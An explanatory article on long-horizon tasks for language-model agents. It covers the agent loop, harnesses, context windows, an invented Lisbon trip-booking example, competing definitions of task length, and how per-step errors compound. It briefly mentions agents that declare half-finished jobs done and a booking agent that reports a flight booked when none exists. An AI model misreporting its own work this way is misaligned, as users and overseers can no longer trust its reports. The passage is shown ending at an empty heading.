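# Long-horizon agent tasks and why coherence over many steps is hard

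## How a language-model agent carries out a task

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal step by step. The model reasons about what to do next, acts through a software tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result and continues from there. A long-horizon task requires many steps, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at more than ten steps.

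Agents fail at long-horizon tasks in ways that asking a model a single question does not reveal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift from their original goal. The same model may handle each step well on its own. Most of the explanation lies in what text the model receives at each step and how that text got there.

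### The loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or buy a ticket by itself, so an ordinary program does these things when the model requests them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read, from standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a few facts about the computer, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program carries out any requested call, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, which the program treats as the end of the job, even if the job is unfinished.

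Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out this loop of reasoning, acting and observing in *ReAct*, and it now underlies most agents. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found a version of the loop in every one.

The program resends the request, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results with each call because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If the program sent only the latest result, the model would receive a list of files with no sign of who wanted it or why. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

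The total amount of text the model reads grows with the square of the number of steps. If the opening prompt takes up 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and each step adds another 1,000, the model reads 12,000 tokens on the twelfth call and 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 78,000 over all twelve. Over 100 steps, it reads about five million. Bolin acknowledges this growth in the data that Codex sends, and explains that caching lets the servers reuse their earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. The computation needed to run the model then grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation, but caching does not shorten the prompt.

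### Model and harness

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the part that determines what the model sees, which tools the model may call, where the system keeps its records and when a run may stop. Barbaste and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness, while Chen and colleagues use "agent" only for the model and its prompting and count the rest as harness. Barbaste and colleagues' broader definition suits measurement better because any test of an agent runs the model and harness together.

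Harnesses differ greatly in size. The smallest of the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of about 100 lines of code and a single tool, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Other differences directly affect long tasks. Google's Gemini CLI stops a session after 100 turns unless the user changes the setting, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, has no such limit by default. With these defaults, a job that needs 150 turns would be cut off in Gemini CLI but could continue in OpenCode, whichever model was used. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update may alter the tools, the handling of past results or the rule for ending the loop, so an agent can suddenly get better or worse with no change to the model.

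It is less clear how much the harness matters to success. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that the harness, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. The source-code study gives some reason for caution. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, tiny Mini-SWE-Agent scored a little over 74% in spring 2026. The far larger OpenHands scored 77.6% and Codex 69.1%. The three ran on different models, so these figures cannot rank the harnesses, but they suggest that a very simple loop can handle many repairs of that size. Both findings could be true if elaborate harnesses help mainly on longer tasks.

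### The context window

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that this includes standing instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, has a window of one million tokens. That would be about 2,500 pages, based on the estimate in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

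A dozen steps of office work use little of a window of that size, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and each may return a long file. Anthropic's servers reject a prompt that is longer than the window, so the harness has to make room before that point. It commonly does this through compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary. Even when a prompt fits, the model may not use all of it well. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

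### An invented example: booking a team's trip

In an invented example, a manager asks an agent to send a team of four to a client's one-day workshop in Lisbon, flying in the evening before and home the evening of the workshop. The only rule is that fares must be refundable. The agent needs twelve steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Steps whose results it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and notes the rule "refundable fares only" | none |
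| 2 | Looks up the four team members in the staff directory | 1 |
| 3 | Opens the client's invitation and notes the date of the workshop | 1 |
| 4 | Checks the team's calendars to see who is free on that date and the day before | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Searches for outbound flights on the evening before the workshop | 1, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Books refundable outbound seats | 1, 4, 5 |
| 7 | Searches for return flights on the evening of the workshop | 1, 3, 4 |
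| 8 | Books refundable return seats | 1, 4, 7 |
| 9 | Books hotel rooms for the night between the two flights | 4, 6, 8 |
| 10 | Reserves a minibus from the airport to the hotel | 4, 6, 9 |
| 11 | Writes the itinerary and enters it in the team's calendars | 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 |
| 12 | Registers the travellers for the workshop on the client's visitor page | 3, 4 |

The agent could do some steps in a different order, such as looking up the team after reading the invitation, or dealing with the return flights before the outbound ones. But the hotel has to come after both flights, and the minibus after the hotel. Every later step depends on the date from step 3, either directly or through a booking that already contains it. The rule from step 1 matters most at steps 6 and 8, and by then many flight listings separate it from the end of the prompt.

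Suppose the invitation gives the date as 14 May, but at step 3 the agent notes 15 May. At step 4 it finds all four people free on the 14th and 15th. It books flights out on the evening of the 14th and home on the evening of the 15th, hotel rooms for the night between, and a minibus to meet the plane. Every tool correctly reports success, because the seats and rooms are available. Neither the airline's system nor the hotel's holds the workshop date, so neither can return an error. At step 12 the agent reaches the first system that does hold it, the client's visitor page, which reports that there is no workshop on 15 May.

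Steps 4 to 11 depend on the wrong date, so the agent has to go through all eight again. It can get a refund for the flights because it followed the rule. If it had bought the cheapest seats, it would have lost eight fares because of one mistaken digit.

The mistake lasts so long partly because it began in a note rather than an action. Yao and colleagues draw this distinction. They write the context at step *t* as the series of past observations and actions, *c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*). An action on the outside world returns a new observation, while a thought returns none and only becomes part of the context for the next step. A wrong flight number would have produced an error message at once, but the wrong date became part of the text that the model read from then on. The right date was also there, in the invitation that the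 tool had returned just above the note. The model could have gone back to it at any later step, but the loop did not require it to.

The trajectory is the full, ordered record of a run's reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. The failure in the Lisbon trip is harder to detect, because all the reservations exist after step 11 and a check that only looked for them would pass. To find out what went wrong, an engineer has to follow the trajectory back from step 12 to a single line at step 3.

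### Coherence

An agent is coherent over a run when its actions stay consistent with one up-to-date picture of the goal, the plan and what it has already done. Chen and colleagues define coherence similarly and contrast it with silent drift, forgotten commitments and self-contradiction.

In the same trip, now with the right date, the calendars at step 4 might show that one of the four people is on leave. A coherent agent would plan for three people from then on. It would book three refundable seats out on 13 May and three home on the 14th, reserve three rooms for the night of the 13th, and list the same three people in the itinerary.

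In an incoherent run, the agent might book three refundable seats for the flight out, then four nonrefundable seats home at the lowest price. It might then book hotel rooms for the night of the 14th, when the team will already be flying home. Each choice has some basis in the prompt, since the staff directory lists four people, low prices are usually welcome, and the workshop is on the 14th. A reviewer who saw the steps one at a time might well approve them all, even though the bookings do not fit together as a trip.

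By this definition, the run with the wrong date was coherent, at least up to step 11. Its bookings were consistent with one another, which made the mistake harder to spot, because a clash between the flights and the hotel would have given the agent a reason to recheck the invitation. So coherence does not guarantee a correct result. But once the visitor page has responded, coherence requires the agent to update its picture and everything that followed from the old date. If the agent corrected the registration to 14 May but left the flights alone, the visitor page would accept the registration, but the run would lose coherence at that step.

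### Several agents on one task

Some systems divide a task among several agents. Usually, a lead agent makes a plan and assigns parts of it to subagents, each of which runs its own loop in its own context window and reports back. A subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. This keeps search results that the lead agent won't need out of its context window.

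The drawback is that no single agent has read everything. If the lead agent in the trip example hands over the return flights with the brief "four seats from Lisbon, evening of 14 May", the subagent cannot know that the fares must be refundable, because it never saw the manager's request. Harnesses handle this in different ways. Codex can start a subagent with the full history of the agent that created it or with only the last few turns, as Barbaste and colleagues found in its code. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic judged multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. Teams have since grown much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one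 that a computer can check line by line. The agents' tools included a shared database.

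## What makes a task long-horizon

Wan and colleagues call a task long-horizon if completing it requires "a substantial sequence of interdependent reasoning and action steps (e.g., > 10)". They add that such a task often involves repeated tool use, combining intermediate results and revising the plan. One of their examples is a question that identifies a footballer only by a pattern of yellow cards across the halves of matches in a given year. To answer it, an agent has to search match databases, check the referees and fit the timings together.

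The figure of ten is only an example, and Wan and colleagues don't derive it. They tested on three sets of questions that they say typically take 20 or more steps: GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants; BrowseComp, a collection of 1,266 hard web searches; and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. Results on tasks that long can't show that anything changes just after the tenth step.

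Other researchers set the threshold elsewhere or give none. *SkillWeaver* (2026), a paper on training data for robots, describes four-step tasks as long-horizon. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) refers to "many interdependent steps" without giving a number. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) also separate short robot tasks from long ones at ten, but they count subtasks. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, the longest tasks have ten subgoals because, with more objects in the workspace, the objects would block one another from being grasped.

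These numbers use different units, so a threshold of ten means little unless the unit is defined. *SkillWeaver* counts picking up the butter as one step and putting it in the basket as another, so packing butter and cream cheese takes four steps. *LADDER* counts placing one object in a container as a single subgoal, so the same job would count as two.

### What counts as a step

The obvious choice of step for a language-model agent is one turn of its loop. Wan and colleagues, for example, write each step as a triple of reasoning, action and observation (*r<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*).

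Suppose a user asks a model to add up 200 expenses, and the model does so in one reply, keeping a running total. Each addition depends on the previous one, so an error at the fortieth item makes every later total wrong. The model takes no actions and reads no results along the way. The task is one step if we count turns of the agent loop, but about 200 if we count lines of reasoning. Errors can accumulate in either kind of step, but an agent that acts also receives new observations, which may expose a mistake or introduce one.

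A slow command can make a task take hours without making it long-horizon. For example, an agent might start a set of software tests that runs for six hours, wait, and read the result, which takes only two or three steps. If the harness makes the agent check progress every minute, the trajectory will contain 360 checks, but those checks don't make the task any more long-horizon. Clock time matters for cost and supervision, but it has little to do with coherence here because the agent has almost nothing to keep track of.

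Bundling causes more trouble. An agent that can write programs may put twelve actions into one script, run it and read a single result. Whether that makes twelve steps or one depends entirely on what the researcher calls an action, and real systems show how far the count can move:

- *CoAct-1* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer. A version that could only write code averaged 1.14 steps per successful task, while one that could only click and type in the graphical interface averaged 11.20 steps per task. The clicking agent handled more types of task, so the two averages do not cover the same work.
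- In *ActionCodec2* (2026), a robot agent needed about 45 decisions per attempt when it specified each position of the arm. With a growing library of reusable movements, the figure fell from 17.0 to 8.3 over four rounds.
- *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) found that one piece of code written by a robot agent carried out 2.1 physical actions on average, against 0.65 per model call with ordinary tools. At those rates, a job of 20 physical actions would take about ten pieces of code or 31 model calls.

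The number of turns can also go up. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) notes that some coding agents already combine several operations in one command. Replacing the command line with small, single-purpose tools may spread the same work over more turns.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) avoids the problem, at least for command-line work, by treating a task as long when the agent must repeatedly read the output of one command before it can decide on the next. An agent can bundle actions if it can predict their results or pass them along automatically, but not if it has to read and think about a result before continuing.

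In the invented Lisbon example, no single script could do everything, because the workshop date is in a written invitation that the model has to read. With suitable tools, the agent might manage with four scripts. The first would fetch the staff list and the invitation, the second would check the calendars, and the third would search for flights in both directions. After choosing the flights, the agent could write a fourth script to book them, pass their dates to the hotel and minibus systems, fill in the calendars and register the team. The twelve steps would shrink to four rounds of reading and deciding. If the chosen seats sold out in the meantime, the last script would have to stop and the agent would need another round. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* traces this kind of length largely to environments that the agent cannot predict.

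### Interdependence

Under Wan and colleagues' definition, summarising a thousand unrelated reports is a large job but not a long-horizon task. It takes an agent at least a thousand steps, but no summary depends on another. A poor summary of report 300 doesn't affect the summary of report 301, and a harness could give each report to a fresh copy of the agent.

That would change if no summary could repeat a point from an earlier one, because the agent would have to know what it had already written. Even without such a rule, a single agent that works through all thousand reports in one context window may run into trouble as the window fills. But this problem comes from how the harness organises the job, and a different harness could avoid it.

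*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) distinguishes the amount of work from the length of the chain. Work exposure, *N*<sub>work</sub>, is the number of required stages that an evaluator can check separately. Dependency depth, *H*<sub>dep</sub>, is the number of stages on the deepest required chain. The thousand summaries have a work exposure of 1,000 and a dependency depth of 1.

If each row of the Lisbon trip table is one stage, the trip has a work exposure of 12 and a dependency depth of 8: the request, the invitation, the calendars, the outbound search, the outbound booking, the hotel, the minibus and the itinerary. The trip therefore passes the ten-step mark if all stages are counted, but not if only the longest chain is. Wan and colleagues' wording does not make clear which count applies.

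*Benchmarking the Residual* points out that both numbers also depend on how the evaluator divides the work. If searching for a flight and booking it counted as one stage, the same trip would have a total of ten and a depth of seven, so it would no longer have more than ten steps on either count.

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reduces this freedom by building the dependencies into its test tasks. Each task combines pieces of office or factory work that have stated inputs, outputs and conditions for completion. Links between the pieces specify which outputs the later one needs and what makes them valid. A task can grow by extending the chain or by adding a join, where one piece needs several earlier results, as the Lisbon hotel needs both flights. A much later stage can also use an early result.

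They then measure length by the text that passes through the tools. A rule-based program completes each task, and for its *R* tool calls they add up the tokens in every call *a<sub>i</sub>* and every result *o<sub>i</sub>*:

*L*<sub>ref</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*=1…*R*</sub> [Tokens(*a<sub>i</sub>*) + Tokens(*o<sub>i</sub>*)]

The tasks run from about 64,000 tokens to a million. This token count does not depend on the agent under test, so an agent's retries cannot inflate it. It is not a minimum, because it includes the program's own repeated queries and rises if a tool returns wordier results. The amount of work and the need for coordination can also grow together in this design, so if agents do worse on the longer tasks, the token count alone is not enough to tell which is responsible.

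### Required steps and steps taken

A task's required steps are the fewest in which anyone could complete it, while steps taken are the number a particular agent used in a particular run. An agent that clicks a dead button fifty times has taken fifty steps, but the task may require only one. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that an agent that spends 50 actions failing at one part of a simple task is failing at a short-horizon task.

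Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, likewise note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. They discuss a real run in a simulated software company, where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, although half a dozen would probably have been enough. The two actions that caused the failure, the renaming and the misdirected message, were the only ones that changed anything outside the agent.

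Researchers still need to record the steps an agent takes, because those steps determine much of the cost and fill the context window. Fifty failed clicks take up space just as fifty useful ones would, so a short task can lead to a long run and the problems that come with it.

But the number of steps a model takes is a poor measure of the task itself, because it depends on the model's behavior as well as the task's requirements. According to *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, recent benchmarks commonly report length as the number of turns a model takes under a generous limit. A model that checks every file twice would make such a benchmark look longer than a model that checks each file once.

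### Intrinsic horizon and compositional depth

Wang, Bai and colleagues formally define a task's intrinsic horizon, H\*, as the minimum number of effective actions that an optimal policy needs to complete it, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Researchers can obtain H\* from an expert's demonstration, a program that solves the task, or a formal description. Wang, Bai and colleagues give H\* = 8 for finding and buying wireless headphones under $200. The actions begin with a search, a price filter and a sort by rating, and end with the checkout. H\* is still 8 if an agent needs thirty attempts to set the price filter.

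This removes retries from the count, but the total still depends on what counts as one action. The eight actions are those a shopper takes on a website. If the shop accepted orders from programs, one script might do several of them.

When the task is a search, H\* also depends on what information the optimal policy starts with. A policy given the footballer's identity could open the right page and finish in a step or two, even though identifying him was the whole difficulty. H\* is therefore only informative for such tasks if the researcher also states what information the optimal policy is allowed at the start.

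Their other measure is compositional depth, *s*, which they intend to capture planning beyond a straight line of actions. They define it as the largest number of decision points on any path through the task:

*s* = max<sub>*p* ∈ paths</sub> |decision_nodes(*p*)|

According to the paper, a purely sequential workflow has *s* = 1, and one that checks a condition, follows one of two plans and then merges the results has *s* = 3. These values are hard to reconcile with the formula, which, read literally, gives one decision for the branching workflow and none for the sequential one.

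In the experiments *s* takes on another meaning, the number of subtasks or levels by which the researchers have extended a task. They extend tasks in depth by inserting steps that no policy can skip, such as extra permission checks in an operating system. They extend them in breadth by joining *k* independent tasks, which gives

H\*<sub>breadth</sub> = H\*<sub>1</sub> + … + H\*<sub>*k*</sub> + ε, with ε ≥ 0,

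where ε covers the extra work of switching between the parts and checking them. Three unrelated purchases of eight actions each would have an intrinsic horizon of at least 24.

Breadth extension can produce a high H\* with very little interdependence. In one web task from Wang, Bai and colleagues, the agent has to find what customers say about a brush, what the user's latest cancelled order cost and what the latest pending order cost. An agent could answer these questions in any order, or three agents could take one each. Wang, Bai and colleagues defend such combinations by arguing that real work often involves several goals at once. Handling several goals is reasonable to test, but it is a different ability from carrying one result correctly through 24 dependent actions.

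They do not propose a universal cut-off for H\* because they think the scale differs too much between domains. A robot agent may fail after a few actions, while a web agent can handle the same number.

### A definition without a number

Wang, Wen and colleagues reject any single step count as a measure of length. They point out that a run can be measured in many ways, including by its tool calls, tokens, clock time, changes to outside systems and number of sessions. Benchmarks differ in which of these they make long. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, runs exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple. RE-Bench sets time budgets of up to eight hours.

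They call a task long-horizon if its outcome "materially depends" on whether the agent, over many interactions, keeps track of the current state, respects the dependencies between steps or recovers from problems. The Lisbon trip clearly meets this definition because the agent has to remember the rule about refundable fares, keep every booking consistent with the workshop date, and fix the bookings later if it notes the wrong date.

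This definition comes closest to what makes long tasks hard, and it excludes the slow command without any counting. But it gives no scale, so a researcher cannot use it to say that one task is twice as long as another or to plot success against length. The condition about recovery may also be too broad. Getting past a dead button depends on trying another route, so even a one-click job could qualify if "materially" is read generously. And an agent that notes the right date the first time has nothing to repair, so the need for recovery depends partly on the agent.

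### Human working time

Another way to measure a task's length is by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. The research group METR uses this unit for its time horizon, a measure of what agents can do. The unit is especially useful because it applies equally to programming, office work and research. The human time also stays the same if an agent bundles actions into a script or clicks a broken button fifty times.

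The time a person takes to complete a task reveals little about the task's structure. Wang, Wen and colleagues regard it as a measure of how demanding a task is, and *Benchmarking the Residual* warns that two tasks of equal human duration may differ greatly in their number of stages, dependency depth and local difficulty. A person might spend four hours on one difficult proof, or on filing 240 receipts at one a minute. An agent could fail at the proof because it can't come up with a single necessary idea, and at the filing because it loses track of which receipts it has done.

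The definitions give different verdicts on the hard cases:

| Case | More than ten interdependent steps | Intrinsic horizon H\* | Depends on state, dependencies or recovery | Human working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand unrelated summaries | Not long | At least 1,000 actions | Not long, if each gets a fresh agent | Weeks |
| Fifty clicks on a dead button | Not long | One action, if one working click is enough | Arguable | Seconds |
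| A test command that runs for six hours | Not long | Two or three actions | Not long | Minutes, leaving out the wait |
| 200 expenses added in one reply | Depends on whether a line of reasoning is a step | One action | Not long, with no repeated interaction | Minutes |
| Twelve dependent actions in one script | Depends on the unit | One or twelve actions | Not long, if the agent reads only the final result | Same with or without the script |

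A task description is most useful for studying coherence when it states the number of required steps, the unit used to count them, and the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. "More than ten steps" can then serve as a rough label for tasks with many interdependent steps. Human working time is better for comparing agents across different kinds of work.

### Long tasks, long context and long-term memory

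Chen and colleagues distinguish "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory", which people often use interchangeably. A long-horizon task requires many sequential decisions or actions. Long context is a property of the model and the software that serves it, and refers to how much text the model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available at a later one, whether in the prompt, in an outside store or in the model's weights.

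A task can involve long context without requiring many steps or memory between sessions. A model might read a 2,000-page contract in one prompt and answer a single question about late deliveries, and it may retain nothing for the next session. An assistant with a small context window can also use memory in a short task, such as when it stores a traveller's preference for aisle seats and uses it a month later in a two-step booking.

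Chen and colleagues give the example of a long task whose context stays short because the harness summarises or discards intermediate results. But their definition counts a summary as a kind of memory, so a cleaner example is a program with forty errors and a compiler that reports only the first one it meets. Each round depends on the one before, because the agent has to fix the current error before the compiler will report the next. The file already contains the earlier repairs. As long as each error can be fixed on its own, the harness needs to show the model only the request, the latest error message and the nearby lines of code.

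In most long tasks, the agent needs information that it can't observe at the current step. The Lisbon agent can't tell from a flight listing that the manager wants refundable fares, so when it books, it has to get that rule from the original request or a saved note. A long task therefore usually requires context or memory, even though neither is part of what makes it long.

*SkillHorizon* shows how they can combine in practice. Liu and colleagues gave their agents an input capacity of 480,000 tokens and triggered compaction at 200,000, while the tool calls and results in their longest reference runs totaled about a million tokens. An agent that generated a similar amount of text could not keep it all in its context window. It could still use its tools to check the state of the simulated business and the files already produced for information it had lost, provided it knew to look.

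## How small error rates add up over many steps

An agent with all the information it needs can still fail a long task, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. The simplest way to estimate how much this matters treats all steps alike. Suppose a task has *N* required steps and the agent carries out each one correctly with probability *p*, its step accuracy. Suppose also that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, and that any mistake spoils the task. The agent gets through two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and through all of them with probability

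success = *p<sup>N</sup>*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all twelve steps of the Lisbon trip 89% of the time. At 95% per step, that would fall to 54%.

The formula can also be turned around to find the length *H* at which success falls to a chosen level *s*. Setting *p<sup>H</sup>* = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

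For *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or just under 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression and rounds up to the next whole step.

| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero | 14 |
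| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 |

The same percentages recur along the diagonals because the chance of success depends almost entirely on the expected number of mistakes, *eN*, where *e* = 1 − *p* is the error rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that the chance of success, (1 − *e*)<sup>*N*</sup>, is never greater than exp(−*eN*), because ln(1 − *e*) is never greater than −*e*. An agent that can expect one mistake per task therefore succeeds at most 37% of the time, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000.

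An error rate that seems negligible can ruin a long task. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will usually complete a task of ten steps, but it will fail most tasks of 100 steps.

The same arithmetic makes small gains very valuable when accuracy is already high. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it moves the halfway point from 69 steps to 693. Adding the same amount to 90% accuracy would move it only from seven steps to eight. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how the length of task that models can complete could keep doubling while their scores on short tests level off. Each doubling requires the error rate to halve, so the gains in step accuracy would get smaller, from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%.

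Every step multiplies the chance of success by *p*, so the ten-step mark in the *COMPASS* definition is not a point where success suddenly drops. At 99% step accuracy, the eleventh step lowers success from 90.4% to 89.5%. If the lowest acceptable success rate were 90%, an agent with 95% step accuracy would fall below it at the third step, one with 99% at the eleventh, and one with 99.9% at the 106th.

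### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher at New York University and then also at Meta, used this formula in 2023 to argue that language models of the current kind have no future. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on one of his keynotes that year, records his conclusion that such models cannot be made factual and that the field should abandon them. In the version of the slide that LeCun (2024) showed at Harvard, *e* is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. He describes this on the slide as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

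If *e* were one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time. LeCun's argument assumes that every token carries the same risk of error, that errors are independent, and that the model cannot undo them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to undo. The same questions apply to an agent's steps.

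The formula assumes that the risk of error is the same at every step and at every task length, and the evidence for this is mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell as a run went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the text they read. By contrast, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) found that the error rate per move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle stayed almost level as the number of disks grew, and its system completed more than a million moves without an error. By the formula, even a 50% chance of finishing a million steps requires an error rate below about one in 1.4 million. So a system can make *e* extremely small, at least for a puzzle whose full strategy fits in the prompt.

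Theory also gives reason to doubt that generating text one token at a time is itself the problem. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), errors should not grow with length in this way if the model is expressive enough to represent the behaviour it is learning. The paper cites a growing body of experiments suggesting that the cause may be a lack of expressiveness. If so, a better model of the same general kind might reduce the problem without the redesign that LeCun calls for.

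### Are the errors independent?

LeCun has acknowledged this assumption. A later version of the slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, adds the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Dependence between errors can raise or lower a task's success rate, even if the accuracy of each step stays the same. Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds in 90 runs out of 100. Both steps succeed in about 81 runs if the errors are independent, 90 if the errors always occur in the same ten runs, and 80 if they never occur in the same run.

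Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *APIFlow-Bench*, using 19 models on simulated web services. They first measured how often each model completed individual subtasks, such as renewing an expired login, and then joined up to 20 subtasks into a chain. They predicted each chain's success rate by multiplying the rates for its subtasks. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates were almost identical, at about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time. These figures exclude two groups that contained many chains no model ever completed.

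Two things may explain why the success rate on 20-subtask chains was higher than *p*<sup>20</sup>, the rate expected if errors were independent. Wan, Nourian and colleagues suggest that a model that copes with the early parts of a simulated world tends to cope with the later parts too, so its failures cluster in certain runs. They also acknowledge that the grading helped. A chain's grade depends on the last subtask and on the earlier results that later work needs, so a run can pass without completing every subtask. The median successful run on a 20-subtask chain made only 14 tool calls. If many of the 20 subtasks were not required, *p*<sup>20</sup> was the wrong prediction, and the gap between it and the actual success rate does not show how far the errors depended on one another.

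*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Across ten models and 23,392 attempts, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, the drop was steeper than the formula predicts. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, since an agent that makes a wrong tool call or forms a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it. This doesn't quite explain the drop, because the formula already counts a run as lost at the first mistake, so later behavior cannot push success below the prediction. A more natural explanation is that the steps in the longer tasks were harder. Success then fell to 50.5% on long tasks and rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones, which a constant risk per step cannot explain either.

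Both studies show that multiplying the success rates of short tasks can badly overestimate or underestimate the success rate on long ones, though neither isolates dependence between errors.

### When an agent can undo its mistakes

In the interview that Sawtell-Rickson describes, the host, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself as it went along. LeCun's definition of *e* complicates this question. If the set of correct answers includes those in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, only a mistake that the model will never correct takes it outside the set, so *e* has to be the rate of those mistakes alone. The formula still holds under this reading, but we can no longer infer *e* from the rate at which the model makes mistakes of any kind.

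Agents have more chances to fix mistakes than a model that answers in one go, because the result of an action can expose an error, as the client's visitor page did in the Lisbon trip.

Wang, Wen and colleagues show how much this can matter with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. A clean run contains no uncorrected mistake, a contaminated run contains one but can still recover, and a failed run cannot recover. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, and a contaminated run recovers with probability *r* or fails with probability *b*.

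| State before the step | Clean afterwards | Contaminated afterwards | Failed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − *q* | *q* | 0 |
| Contaminated | *r* | 1 − *r* − *b* | *b* |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With *q* = 0.03, *b* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.25, 97% of runs are clean after one step and 3% are contaminated. At the second step, 97% of the clean runs stay clean and a quarter of the contaminated ones recover, so the clean share is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.25, or 94.8%. By then, 5% of all runs are contaminated and 0.15% have failed.

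After 100 steps, if the agent never repairs anything (*r* = 0), only about 10% of its runs survive, meaning that they have not failed for good, and just under half of the survivors are clean. With *r* = 0.25, about 60% survive and nearly all of those are clean. The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases, but in the second it repairs five out of six before they become fatal.

Wang, Wen and colleagues chose these numbers as an illustration, and the numbers do not describe any measured agent. The model is still useful for comparing two ways to improve an agent. If *r* starts at zero, halving the rate of new mistakes to 0.015 raises survival at 100 steps from 0.11 to 0.31. Raising *r* to 0.05 instead has almost exactly the same effect. An agent that never notices its mistakes would therefore gain a lot from even a modest ability to notice them.

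Even with recovery, the decline remains exponential as long as some mistakes become fatal. With *r* = 0.25, roughly 0.5% of the surviving runs fail at each step once the shares have settled, so the agent will still fail a long enough task. If no mistake were ever fatal (*b* = 0), the clean share would level off at *r* / (*q* + *r*), or 89%.

The value of *b* depends on the environment as much as on the agent. In the Lisbon trip, nonrefundable fares would have raised *b*. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for tasks with many irreversible actions and little feedback, and weakest for tasks where the agent can test its work and try again.

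### Hazard rates and half-lives

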